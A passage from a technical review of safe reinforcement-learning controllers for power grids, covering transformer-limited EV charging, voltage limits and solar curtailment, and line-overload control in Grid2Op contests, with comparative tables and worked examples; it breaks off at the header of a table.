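The task is to follow the profile as closely as possible with no overload and a mean satisfaction of at least 0.95. Round-robin with the projection meets both constraints, and its tracking error is 8 kWh a day above the optimum. TC-CPL still causes slight overload, and its tracking error is 28 kWh a day above the optimum. By the operator's criteria, round-robin with the projection therefore performs better at this site, at least on absolute error. TC-CPL's training minimised squared error, and the team does not report how the two methods compare on that measure.

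The advantage of TC-CPL, the learned controller, is better service to drivers. It delivered about 2 kWh more per day than the projected rule, with higher mean satisfaction. Even without the projection, round-robin left 5.2% of cars with less than 80% of the expected charge, compared with 2.1% under TC-CPL. An operator who cares mainly about the worst-served drivers could reasonably prefer TC-CPL.

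Adding delivered energy to tracking error, as before, explains the poor tracking. The operator bought 222.7 kWh a day for this site, well above what the cars could use, so even the optimum misses the profile by 94.2 kWh. Round-robin never exceeds the profile. TC-CPL's delivered energy and tracking error add up to 244.6 kWh, which means it charged about 11 kWh a day above the profile and fell further short at other times. The satisfaction target of 0.98 in training probably encouraged this, since charging a car early protects against an unexpected departure. Round-robin would have missed that target, so the two controllers partly reflect different trade-offs between tracking and service.

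Limiting TC-CPL's corrections to a quarter of full power may offer a compromise. With this limit, its tracking error fell to 106.6 kWh and it delivered 122.1 kWh, but it could no longer cancel round-robin's commands and overloaded the transformer by 1.07 kWh a day. Adding a projection could remove that overload, but nobody has yet reported testing the combination.

The projection also removed the remaining overload from the short-trained version of TC-CPL, the learned policy. This reduced delivered energy by only 0.035%, compared with 1.9% for round-robin, because there was little overload left to correct.

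### Wrong readings and other limits of the test

The simulator gave TC-CPL exact readings in all but a few separate tests, including the household load for the interval it was about to control. A real meter could only provide the load up to the start of that interval. In the separate tests, the team corrupted the readings at the small site, using fully trained policies without the projection.

| Error in the readings | Overload (kWh/day) | Days with overload | Worst excess |
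|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.5 kW |
| Household load 20% too high | 0.000 | 0% | 0 kW |
| Household load 20% too low | 0.012 | 4.4% | 1.7 kW |
| Household load 15 minutes old | 0.020 | 6.4% | 3.4 kW |
| Port status wrong 10% of the time | 0.112 | 13.4% | 8.5 kW |
| Port data 15 minutes late | 0.164 | 22.6% | 7.2 kW |

Errors in the load readings had little effect. Household load at this site peaks at about 23 kW, so a 20% error can exceed the 2.1 kW back-off, but the transformer is seldom close enough to its limit for such an error to matter. Reading the load 20% too high reduced satisfaction by 0.009.

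Wrong port data was worse because the controller doesn't correct commands to ports that seem empty or full. Those ports get the original round-robin command, which is set without regard to the transformer. Sending no power to ports with doubtful data would avoid this but would reduce charging somewhat. Even with the late port data, overload remained less than a tenth of round-robin's.

The projection's record of no violations depends on the same exact reading of household load. With older readings, it would need a back-off based on how much the load changes between readings, which would reduce the energy round-robin delivers a little further.

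Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues would train TC-CPL only in simulation, because it overloads transformers while it explores. They would add the projection wherever small overloads are unacceptable, and retrain the policy whenever the site's layout or load changes. The study does not model transformer temperature or ageing, so it does not show whether round-robin's short overloads would have shortened the transformer's life. The sensor tests covered only the small site.

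### How other charging studies compare

*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, by Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), gives the clearest case of a learner that is safe because it does so little. They used the same simulator to model a workplace with 25 chargers behind one transformer, where cars can also feed power back. Their learner, a soft actor-critic, is trained to lower carbon emissions. It kept overload below 7 kWh a day in all five supply scenarios, compared with 426 to 1,093 kWh when every car charged at full power on arrival. However, driver satisfaction was only 49% to 56%.

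In the scenario without local wind or solar power, the cars took in 341 kWh and gave back 330 kWh. In the other four scenarios, they gave back more than they took in. The drivers' satisfaction score therefore mostly reflects the charge the cars arrived with.

A rule that charges each car as late as possible, using the same knowledge of departure times, did better than the learner. In the three scenarios where solar, wind or both supplied 50% of the charging load, the rule had satisfaction of 85% to 89%, with less overload and lower emissions than the learner. The learner's overload also did not stay low when Ou and colleagues varied charging demand in one of these scenarios. It ranged from 89 kWh at low demand to 181 kWh at high demand.

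In *Physics-informed reinforcement learning for large-scale EV smart charging*, Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2026) also found that standard learners served drivers poorly. They simulated 150 chargers on an overloaded 34-node network where the voltage leaves its permitted band even if no car charges. Driver satisfaction was 52% with no charging, 58% with soft actor-critic and 69% with PPO. Their method trains the policy through the equations for voltage and battery charge, so it can calculate how each action affects both. It reached 96% satisfaction with 18% fewer voltage violations than TD3, the standard algorithm it builds on, and came close to a planner with perfect foresight. The standard learners ran with default settings, which may have widened the gap.

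These results, like TC-CPL's, suggest that learners given the limits and the relevant physics can reduce both violations and unmet demand, while generic learners tend to fail on at least one. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) reports the same pattern. Its group of controllers, trained with Lagrange multipliers, had about 45% fewer voltage violations and up to 35% less unmet demand than other learned methods.

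The largest of the recent tests, *HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026), simulated 200 to 3,218 cars on five versions of an Australian network and added a run-time filter that uses a linear grid model. The filter cut the share of hourly voltage readings outside the limits from 3.9–7.7% to 0.5–3.4%, and at least 99% of cars left within ten percentage points of their target charge. Letting the filter make larger changes only when the predicted risk was high gave a better reward on all five networks than always allowing the maximum. A centralised learner in the same study had practically no violations, but only 72% to 80% of its cars left close enough to their target.

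Tight limits seem to be harder for learning methods in general. Eland (2025), in *Improving EV Aggregators' Workplace Charging*, found that a safe learning method performed about as well as the offline optimum when the transformer had ample capacity, but its performance declined when household load rose and the limit fell. TC-CPL's results follow the same pattern. It clearly outperformed round-robin in the district with ample capacity, but its results at the small transformer were mixed.

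Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Sajedi-Hosseini, Ou, Orfanoudakis and Eland all used EV2Gym with Dutch charging data, so an error in the simulator could affect all four. One such error is that it leaves out charging losses. When the TC-CPL team counted them at the small site, round-robin's overload rose from 1.86 to 2.13 kWh a day.

Such errors can also favour one controller over another without causing a crash or an implausible result. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own comparison of five charging controllers in a different simulator and found five defects of this kind. One shrank a reward term to about a ten-thousandth of its intended size for two of the learners, and another inflated a count of rejected cars by a factor that reached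 125 or more. A third made station failures depend on how many random numbers each controller used, so controllers meant to face the same days faced different ones.

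## Worked case: voltage limits and solar curtailment

Charging cars lowers the voltage along a street, and rooftop solar raises it. A controller can always bring a high voltage down by curtailing (discarding) solar energy, so an overly cautious controller curtails more than it needs to. There is less evidence on the trade-off between violations and curtailment than on the equivalent trade-off for vehicle charging, because several of the main studies count violations but not the energy lost.

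### Why solar power raises the voltage

Power flows back from a house to the transformer only if the house pushes the local voltage up. Let $P$ be the active power exported at the end of a street, $Q$ the reactive power exported with it, and $R$ and $X$ the resistance and reactance of the wires. The current is $(P-jQ)/V$, and multiplying it by $R+jX$ gives the voltage difference along the wires. The imaginary part mostly shifts the timing of the voltage wave, and the real part raises its size by

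$$\Delta V\approx\frac{RP+XQ}{V}$$

Suppose the houses at the end of a 400-volt street export 50 kW through wires with a resistance of 0.2 ohms and a reactance of 0.08 ohms. This raises the voltage at their end by $0.2\times 50{,}000/400=25$ volts, or 6.25%. If the voltage may rise by at most 5% and the transformer is at exactly 400 volts, the houses can export only 40 kW.

The transformer's own voltage matters just as much. In a simulated Swiss neighbourhood in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), the supplying grid is already at 1.046 times nominal voltage, and the limit is 1.05. In the example, that margin would allow about 3 kW of exports.

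### Four ways to bring it down

Reactive power is usually the cheapest remedy. If the inverters absorb 25 kvar, $Q$ is negative and the voltage falls by 5 volts, which is enough to allow the export of all 50 kW. But active and reactive power share the inverters' rating $S$, since $P^2+Q^2\le S^2$, so this requires a total rating of 56 kVA. With 50 kVA, the best choice is to export 46.9 kW and absorb 17.3 kvar. This curtails 3.1 kW, compared with 10 kW if curtailment were used alone.

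A battery at the end of the street could instead absorb the surplus 10 kW, but a 30 kWh battery is full after three hours. If the controller fills it during the morning, it has no spare capacity at noon. Flexible load, such as water heaters and parked cars, can also absorb the surplus if people can use the energy at that hour. Curtailment is the last resort because it wastes energy.

A cautious controller that holds the voltage rise to 3% without using the other remedies exports 24 kW and curtails 16 kW that the limit would have allowed. An aggressive controller exports all the available power and exceeds the limit by 1.25% of nominal voltage.

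### Same limits, eight times the curtailment

*Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (Vassallo, Benzerga et al., 2024) shows how much the reward matters. The simulated street has 20 customers, all with solar panels. A DDPG learner sets each inverter's reactive power, and an inverter curtails its active power whenever the reactive power command leaves too little capacity for it. The team trained the learner on about four months of data and tested it on the next eight months, when the panels could have produced 47.5 MWh.

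| Reward | Solar energy curtailed | Steps with high / low voltage | Highest voltage (times nominal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 1,677 / 493 | 1.119 |
| Voltage only | 20.7 MWh (44%) | 0 / 0 | 1.032 |
| Voltage and small actions | 2.65 MWh (5.6%) | 0 / 0 | 1.050 |
| Voltage, small actions and fairness | 8.77 MWh (18%) | 0 / 0 | 1.041 |

The voltage-only controller was over-conservative, since the second controller also stayed within the limits and curtailed an eighth as much solar output. The voltage-only controller's reward penalised every deviation from nominal, including harmless ones inside the band, so it used large amounts of reactive power and lost solar output as a side effect. However, the second controller let the voltage rise to only 0.03% of nominal below the upper limit, and it had exact readings of every load and voltage, so it would need a back-off from that limit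 on a real street.

An earlier design, *Fully Decentralized Reinforcement Learning-based Control of Photovoltaics in Distribution Grids* (2020), penalises voltage only outside a chosen band and adds a reward for solar output with weight $\mu$. A high $\mu$ leads to nearly full output with little reactive support, while a $\mu$ near zero barely rewards using the panels. The change between the two can be abrupt. In the 50 kW example without reactive power, each kW above 40 adds a voltage penalty of 0.025 points and an output reward of $0.02\mu$ points. The best export is therefore 40 kW when $\mu$ is below 1.25 and the full 50 kW when it is above.

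### When a breach itself causes curtailment

Overvoltage protection in inverters can make the two failures occur together. *Incremental Volt/Var Control for Distribution Networks via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2024) simulates a 42-node network where a solar plant disconnects if its voltage exceeds 1.06 times nominal, or stays above 1.05 for ten minutes. In the street example, exporting 50 kW would trip this protection, and the street could lose all 50 kW even though cutting 10 kW would have been enough.

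The method optimises two settings of a local reactive-power rule, subject to an allowed probability of violation. With that probability set to 5% and 20%, fewer violations coincided with less curtailment, because fewer plants disconnected. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a sweep of violations against curtailed energy, although its controller is not learned. None of the learned-controller studies in this case varies a penalty or margin and plots violations against curtailed energy, so they don't show a trade-off frontier.

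### Community batteries with separate cost estimates

*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (Huang, Yang and Wang, 2026) reports violations, curtailment and cost together. The simulations use two standard feeders with solar on about 80% of the buses and cars charging overnight, so voltages run high at noon and low at night. The smaller feeder has 33 buses and four batteries of 1,000 kWh each, and the larger has 69 buses and nine batteries. Every five minutes, the controller sets the batteries' active and reactive power, the inverters' reactive power and the share of solar output to curtail.

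The CMDP has three costs: the size of voltage violations, their number, and line overload. Each has its own critic and Lagrange multiplier. The full method also has a grid encoder, a neural network that condenses recent measurements. The encoder weights connections between buses by line impedance and capacity, and its training penalises estimates that break the laws of power flow. The table shows averages over 100 test days and five runs.

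| Controller | Feeder | Cost (AUD/day) | Solar curtailed (kWh/day) | Bus readings outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalties | 33 buses | 1,425 | 111 | 0.87% |
| Separate critics | 33 buses | 1,453 | 105 | 0.79% |
| Combined cost critic, encoder | 33 buses | 1,409 | Not reported | 0.58% |
| Separate critics, encoder | 33 buses | 1,382 | 68 | 0.37% |
| PPO with penalties | 69 buses | 2,965 | 227 | 1.22% |
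| Separate critics | 69 buses | 3,265 | 282 | 0.84% |
| Combined cost critic, encoder | 69 buses | 3,118 | Not reported | 0.79% |
| Separate critics, encoder | 69 buses | 3,061 | 241 | 0.60% |

With the same encoder, separating the critics cut the total size of voltage violations by 52% on the smaller feeder and 41% on the larger one. It cut line overload by 6% and 10%, respectively. Costs were about 2% lower, a difference well within the spread between runs.

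Whether reducing violations increases curtailment depends on the feeder. On the smaller feeder, the full method curtailed 39% less than PPO and had fewer violations. On the larger one, replacing PPO's penalties with multipliers and separate critics raised curtailment by 24% and cost by 10%. Adding the encoder reversed most of both increases, leaving curtailment 6% and cost 3% above PPO's, differences too small to distinguish from chance. It seems that better information about the grid improved the trade-off between violations and curtailment, while stricter constraint handling alone reduced violations by increasing curtailment.

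The timing of curtailment supports this reading. Huang and colleagues report the share of curtailment that fell in hours of strong sun. On the larger feeder, that share works out to about 199 kWh a day for the full method and 149 kWh for PPO. In the remaining hours, the full method curtailed 42 kWh and PPO 78 kWh. The full method therefore curtailed more than PPO when high voltage was likely and wasted less solar energy at other times. PPO also tended to fill the batteries early in the solar peak.

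The best controller still falls far short of enforcing the voltage limits strictly. On the smaller feeder, it breaches them in 0.37% of readings, or about 35 times a day, counting each bus and five-minute step separately. Dividing the reported size of violations by their number gives an average breach of about 7% of nominal voltage beyond the limit, and 15% for PPO. Breaches that large would endanger appliances, so either the simulated conditions were extreme or the published units are inconsistent. The controller has no safety filter, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work.

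### A safety layer without a network model

*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) addresses the problem that building owners who sell flexibility to the market rarely have the utility's network data. On a simulated 33-bus feeder, five buildings each have 150 kW of solar panels and a 25 kWh battery, and can cut up to half their net demand. A learned linear model predicts the voltage at every bus from loads and actions. A safety layer then projects the five controllers' joint action onto the set of actions that the model predicts to be safe.

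Over a test week, the controllers with this layer had no voltage violations, and their net benefit was 12% below an offline optimum computed with optimal power flow. When a voltage penalty replaced the layer, the same learner had one violation and a 15% gap. MAPPO had three violations and a 16% gap. The safe controllers used demand cuts and batteries more cautiously than the optimum did. Mylonas and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about limits that apply later, such as the charge required at the end of the day, so the voltage layer may not have caused the 12% gap.

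The comparison is weak, though, because the penalty for the other learners was only €1 per unit of nominal voltage, so a breach of 1% cost one cent. As written, the formula also adds up voltages over the whole period before comparing them with the limit, so slack in some hours can cancel breaches in others.

The layer's record also calls for caution because its voltage model has an average error of 0.14% of nominal, and the projection includes no back-off to allow for it. The team generated the training data with power-flow calculations, which require the network model that the owners lack. Without that model, a real community would need voltage measurements from all 33 buses.

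### Corrections modelled on a human operator

Akter and Nazaripouya (2026), in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, train a controller with corrections to its unsafe actions. The corrections come from a program that imitates a human operator, and no people took part. The program simulates each proposed action and intervenes if any voltage would leave the permitted band. It first tries switching capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, then adjusts the batteries' reactive power, and finally their active power. The controller, a soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, receives both the rejected action and the corrected one, and training moves its choices closer to the correction.

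The team switched the corrections off for the test, which covered 50 days of 24 steps on a 13-node feeder.

| Training method | Voltage readings outside the band | Power losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.82% | 11.0 kW |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.49% | 5.0 kW |
| Soft actor-critic with multiplier | 0.41% | 5.4 kW |
| Simpler rule-based corrections | 0.36% | 5.6 kW |
| Multiplier and operator-style corrections | 0% | 4.4 kW |

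The learner seems to have learned from the corrections, unlike the islanding controller described earlier, which fell short once its filter was removed. Its largest deviation was 4.9%, just under the 5% limit. Its advantage in losses is less certain, because during training it had slightly higher losses than both soft actor-critic baselines. The controller cannot curtail the panels, so the study cannot test whether enforcing the voltage limit reduces solar output.

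### The rules already inside the inverter

Most new inverters can regulate voltage without a central controller. *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments* (2026) describes the two usual droop rules. Under volt-var, the inverter absorbs more reactive power as its own voltage rises, up to a maximum. Under volt-watt, it reduces active power as the voltage rises. A learned controller has to improve on these rules to be worth using.

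The volt-var rule alone can remove most curtailment. *Two-Stage Bidirectional Inverter Equivalent Circuit Model for Distribution Grid Steady-State Analysis* (2025) uses optimal power flow on a network with 3,088 inverters to minimise the curtailment of the worst-affected ones. When the inverters exported only active power, the optimiser had to curtail 5.42% of output at one inverter rating and 9.57% at a higher one. When they followed the volt-var rule, curtailment fell to zero and 1.12%, respectively. Each solution took about six minutes, fast enough for 15-minute intervals.

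Few studies compare droop rules directly with learned controllers. Vassallo, Huang, Mylonas and their colleagues did not, and neither did Akter and Nazaripouya. In the PowerZooJax task with 141 buses, the plain learner kept its small lead over a droop rule under heavier load, with 0.23 violation steps a day against the rule's 0.33. But Pan and colleagues found that no voltage in this task rose above the substation's, even with twice the solar capacity, so the task tests only low voltage.

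Inverters in the field may not follow the rules that simulations assume. *Curtailment and Network Voltage Analysis Study (CANVAS)* analysed Australian rooftop systems and found that only 0.5% of inverters followed the reference volt-var curves, while 80% supplied no reactive power. Correcting their settings might achieve much of the benefit expected from a learned controller, at far lower cost. The two approaches can also be combined. Su and colleagues describe controllers that adjust the droop curves instead of commanding each inverter directly, so the inverter can keep responding to its own voltage if communication fails.

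### Who loses the energy

Average curtailment is low in Australia, but some households lose much more. APVI's *Rooftop solar PV curtailment raises fairness concerns* reports an average export loss below 1%, while a few households repeatedly lose up to 20% of their generation. UNSW's *CER integration independent review* (2023), prepared for the Sydney network company Ausgrid, found an average below 2% and losses of up to 25% at some sites. Volt-watt caused the most curtailment, followed by inverters disconnecting.

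Location explains much of the difference. As with the near and far chargers earlier, a cut at the far end relieves the voltage most. Suppose two customers on the 400-volt street can each export 30 kW. The wires to the near one have a resistance of 0.1 ohms, and those to the far one 0.2 ohms, half of it shared. The far customer's voltage stays within 5% if

$$0.1\,P_{\text{near}}+0.2\,P_{\text{far}}\le 8\ \text{kW}\cdot\Omega$$

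At full export, the left side is 9. Meeting the limit by reducing only the far customer's export requires a 5 kW cut. Reducing both customers' exports equally requires 3.3 kW from each, or 6.7 kW in total, which wastes a third more energy.

Central coordination can make curtailment less evenly shared among customers. In *The Added Value of Coordinating Inverter Control* (2020), some customers lost up to 20% more solar energy to curtailment under coordinated control than with inverters acting on their own, while others lost none. Adding a fairness term shifted curtailment towards customers near the transformer so that those at the end of the feeder could export more.

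Fairness also increases curtailment under learned controllers. Vassallo and colleagues added a term that penalises differences between customers' curtailment at each step, which raised the total from 2.65 to 8.77 MWh, an extra 13% of all solar production. Fairness probably requires a smaller increase than this, because the fairer controller also kept its highest voltage further below the limit. Even with this term, a single customer bore all the curtailment at one step.

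Reactive power control can avoid some of the solar curtailment needed to meet voltage limits. In *Fair Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources with Volt-Var Control and PV Curtailment* (2022), fair schemes with volt-var control curtailed more than an unfair scheme that also used it, but less than a coordinated scheme without it. The definition of fairness also matters, because dividing curtailment equally among exporters took the largest proportion from those who exported least.

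Fairness can also apply over a day instead of at every moment. *Model-Free Approach to Fair Solar PV Curtailment Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained controllers on both requirements. Requiring equal treatment at each step concentrated curtailment in the midday peak, while requiring it only over the day let the controller spread curtailment over more hours. Households' total electricity cost rose as the distribution became more equal, so the network company or its regulator has to decide how much energy to give up for equal treatment.

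## Worked case: line limits on transmission networks

A controller on a local distribution network can usually stay within its limits by charging fewer cars or curtailing more solar power. A transmission controller seldom has such an option, and doing too little can be as dangerous as doing too much. Cities draw power regardless of what the controller does, and that power has to flow over some set of lines. In simulation, doing nothing often leads to a blackout.

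### How an overload spreads

Protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line before the heat does lasting damage. The line's power then moves to other lines at once. If that overloads one of them, it disconnects too, and the failures can continue until whole regions lose supply. The rules of a contest for grid controllers, CodaLab's *L2RPN NEURIPS 2020* (2020), include a simplified version of this process. A line may stay above its limit for two five-minute steps before it disconnects, but a line above twice its limit disconnects immediately, so a weakened grid can collapse within a single step.

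Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 80 MW each. If lightning takes out one line, the other has to carry all 160 MW, which is 60% above its limit. Under the contest's rules, the controller then has about ten minutes to reduce the flow before the second line disconnects as well.

### The N-1 rule

Grid operators prevent such situations with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components in service to stay within its limits after losing any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Under this rule, the two lines may carry only 100 MW together, because either must be able to carry the whole flow if the other fails. Half of their combined rating is deliberately left unused. A controller that runs each line at 50% therefore uses all the capacity the rule allows. Running each at 80% would break the rule, even though neither line would exceed its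 own limit.

The rule costs less capacity where more lines share the flow. Three equal lines can use 67% of their combined rating and five can use 80%. In a meshed network, operators check a condition for every line $\ell$ and every possible outage $k$:

$$|f_\ell+D_{\ell k}\,f_k|\le F_\ell$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the outage, $D_{\ell k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the limit of line $\ell$. For two parallel lines, $D_{\ell k}$ is 1. A grid with 186 lines, the size of a common test network, has 34,410 such conditions for line outages alone.

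Fast control can recover some of the reserved capacity. If the surviving line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, and the operator can reliably reduce the flow to 100 MW in that time, the two lines together may carry 120 MW before the outage. Dynamic line ratings can also raise the limits in favourable weather.

A learner that minimises expected cost won't necessarily follow the N-1 rule. Suppose that cutting the flow from 160 to 100 MW costs €6,000 an hour, and that losing a line at 160 MW would cause a blackout costing €50 million. The learner would make the cut only if the chance of losing a line exceeded 0.012% an hour, or about one loss a year. The N-1 rule requires the cut however rare such outages are. A learner trained in a simulator with few outages could therefore learn to use the capacity that the rule holds in reserve.

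### Switching, redispatch and curtailment

Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describe how engineers at RTE, the French transmission operator, relieve overloaded lines. The engineers can change how lines connect at substations, pay power plants to change their output (redispatch), or curtail wind and solar power. Batteries may become another option.

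Switching costs almost nothing because the operator owns the equipment. It can increase the total power that parallel lines can carry, because power divides among them according to their electrical properties, regardless of their limits. Suppose parallel lines A and B have limits of 100 MW and 200 MW, and B has twice the reactance of A. Two-thirds of the power then flows through A, which reaches its limit at a total of 150 MW, while B carries only 50 MW. Opening A sends all the power through B and raises the maximum total to 200 MW.

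Opening line A gains 50 MW but removes the N-1 reserve. With both lines in service, the pair can carry 100 MW, and the connection survives the loss of either line. Once A is open, losing B cuts the connection completely. A test that checks only present line loadings would reward the switch, but an operator might well refuse it.

Operators can also split a substation. Each line, generator and load there connects to one of two busbars (the conductors that join them), and moving some of these connections to the other busbar changes the paths power can take. A substation with seven connections has 63 alternative arrangements, and a large one has more than 65,000, so searching every combination across a whole grid is impractical.

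Redispatch is easier to search but expensive. Moving 60 MW of generation from one side of the congested lines to the other means paying one plant to produce less and another more. Under the contest's rules, this costs twice the energy moved times the market price. At €50 per MWh, that comes to the €6,000 an hour in the example above. Grid2Op's code takes the market price from the most expensive generator running.

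### Grid2Op and its contests

Most learned controllers for line switching train in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. In each five-minute step, the controller receives the flows, generation and demand and chooses an action, and the simulator then solves the power-flow equations. The simulator also schedules maintenance and can include an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning. Van der Sar and colleagues list test grids with between five and 118 substations. The controller can rearrange substations on these grids, which it could not do in the generator-scheduling task of Pan and colleagues, described earlier.

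Since 2019, RTE and its partners have run a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which have used Grid2Op since 2020. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 edition, which drew more than 300 participants. Each controller ran on 24 hidden week-long test scenarios. In one track, an opponent attacked heavily loaded lines, and in the other, the share of renewable energy varied.

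A team from Baidu won both tracks with a learned policy, scoring 59.3 out of 100 in the track with an opponent and 51.1 in the track with varying renewables. A simple expert system, which simulated a fixed list of 200 switching actions and chose among them, came second in the renewables track with 49.3. A similar system came fifth in the opponent track with 41.4, so learning gave a clearer advantage there. Nine of the 24 scenarios in the opponent track, mostly in winter when demand was high, were not completed by any of the leading controllers. Nobody has shown whether a better controller could have completed them.

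The ten best teams in each track all simulated candidate actions before choosing one, much like the safety filters described earlier. They also used rules such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit.

### How the score weighs survival against cost

The 2019 contest rewarded spare capacity directly. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a score that added up the margins on all lines and gave zero for any scenario with a cascading failure. Larger margins reduce losses and leave room for unexpected events, but under this score a controller could gain points by reducing the flow on lines that were already well within their limits.

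The 2020 contest used operating cost instead. It added up the cost of energy losses and redispatch, and after a blackout it charged for all the demand left unserved until the end of the scenario, at a multiple of the market price. Suppose a grid supplies 2,000 MW, the price is €50 per MWh and the multiple is 2. A blackout halfway through a week-long scenario then costs €16.8 million, while redispatching 60 MW unnecessarily all week costs about €1 million. Serré and colleagues write that under the similar 2022 score, a controller that survives a scenario always scores better than one that does not, even if its actions cost more.

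The organisers then converted costs into points. In 2020, an immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, completing the scenario scored 80, and reducing operating costs could add another 20. No team earned any of those 20 points. Baidu's team had trained its policy with a reward for survival time alone, a sensible choice under this scale. A high score therefore shows that a controller avoids blackouts, but the controller may still redispatch far more than necessary.

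The score's zero point also complicates comparisons. In *L2RPN Sandbox, on the case14 file Forum*, djmax008 (2020) asked why a controller that completed a whole scenario scored zero. An organiser replied that doing nothing would also have completed it, and that the controller had not reduced costs.

Later contests added objectives. The 2022 edition simulated a grid with less than 3% fossil generation and let controllers curtail renewables and use batteries. *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (2024), a talk on a solution to the 2023 edition, lists low cost, no blackouts and low-carbon energy as its aims. The consultancy Artelys won that edition, according to its own white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024).

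### RL2Grid: constraints that make matters worse

The contests had no separate budget for violations. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, added one to a set of Grid2Op tasks that each last a month. Their reward combines survival, spare line capacity and economic cost. The constrained versions add one of two costs:

- **Loss of supply:** a cost whenever generation falls short of demand or part of the grid becomes isolated, with a budget of zero.
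- **Line overload:** a cost for each overloaded line in each step, and for each line that disconnects because of an overload, with a fixed budget for the whole month.

The overload cost counts lines and ignores the size of the overload.

The team first tested plain reinforcement learning agents, with and without simple rules from grid operators. Under the idle rule, the controller acts only when a line is above 95% of its limit. The recovery rule also returns the grid step by step to its original layout when all lines are below that level. The table shows the average share of the month that PPO kept the grid running, using 50 switching actions.

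| Grid | PPO | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with outages and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

With the idle rule, the learner intervened less and kept the grid running longer, evidently because leaving the grid alone when its lines are well below their limits avoids harmful switching. None of these controllers came close to running a larger grid for a month.

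On the 14-substation grid, adding a Lagrange multiplier made PPO worse. The resulting agent survived poorly under either constraint, often exceeded its constraint budget, and overloaded lines more severely than plain PPO. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn.

The way the constraints are written may contribute to the problem. Loss of supply ends the episode, so its cost appears only in the last step and gives the learner little guidance on which earlier action caused it. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a blackout four hours ahead counts only 0.6% as much as an immediate one. The multiplier also never falls when the budget is zero, as explained earlier. The set-up itself is somewhat unclear, because the appendix lists a budget of 50 for loss of supply and zero for overloads, the reverse of what the main text implies.

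### MARL2Grid-TR: cautious controllers that still fail

Real grids have several control centres, each responsible for its own area. In *MARL2GRID-TR*, Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the grid among several learners. They use the same two kinds of constraint, with budgets of zero for loss of supply and 50 for overloads, and test the trained controllers on two years of data for the 14-substation grid.

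| Controller | No constraint | Loss-of-supply constraint | Overload constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 18% | – | – |
| Three learners (MAPPO) | 79% | 19% | 4% |
| One learner (PPO) | 38% | 4% | 1% |

The figures are the average share of an episode that each controller survived. The best constrained controller did about as well as doing nothing, and the others did much worse. Marchesini and colleagues found that the constrained MAPPO policies tended to take one switching action that increased line margins and then change nothing else. These policies were too passive to keep the grid running, although the team describes the policies' constraint satisfaction as promising.

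A controller can satisfy the overload constraint and still cause an early blackout, because the overload budget covers the whole episode. A controller that overloads one line in 1% of steps accumulates about 81 violations over a 28-day episode, exceeding the budget of 50. If it causes a blackout after one day, it accumulates only three. Training to reduce violations could therefore favor controllers that fail early, which would fit the lower survival under the overload constraint. Nobody has tested this explanation. It would help to report overloads per day survived and to keep counting violations after a blackout.

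The idle rule improved one controller on this grid, but it reduced survival to about 20% when several learners were switching lines. The team attributes the drop to the rule leaving the learners too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

Redispatch was easier to learn than switching. On the 118-substation grid, doing nothing survived 29% of the episode, and a rule that reconnects lines whenever possible survived 34%. With the idle rule, which blocks actions while every line is below 90% of its limit, MAPPO survived 58% and PPO 67%. A third learner, MASAC, survived only 25%. The idle rule limits needless redispatch, but the reward is the average spare capacity of the lines and leaves out the cost of redispatch, so it doesn't favor the cheapest remedy when a controller does act. The team did not test constrained learners on this task.

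Neither benchmark enforces the N-1 rule. A controller trained with random outages learns to keep some reserve, but this doesn't ensure that the grid could survive any single outage at every moment. Both teams name explicit N-1 security as a needed improvement.

Constrained learning can succeed in Grid2Op. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* reports that its learner survived longer and had lower violation costs than several others on grids with 36 and 118 substations. The learner has a separate critic for violations, and a large language model proposes better actions for poor examples in the training data. A power-flow simulation checks each proposal before the learner uses it. The method also beat other learners that use safety costs, which suggests that the improved examples account for much of the gain.

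### A hierarchical policy with a run-time shield

Malik uses a shield that checks actions while the controller runs, rather than adding a constraint to training. A high-level policy proposes either disconnecting one line or doing nothing. The shield simulates one step ahead and, if a line would exceed 98% of its limit, replaces the action with doing nothing. Malik compares four variants trained on a 14-substation grid, testing them there with forced line outages and then, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

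| Variant | Small grid: steps survived | Small grid: peak loading | Small grid: vetoes | Large grid: peak loading | Large grid: vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
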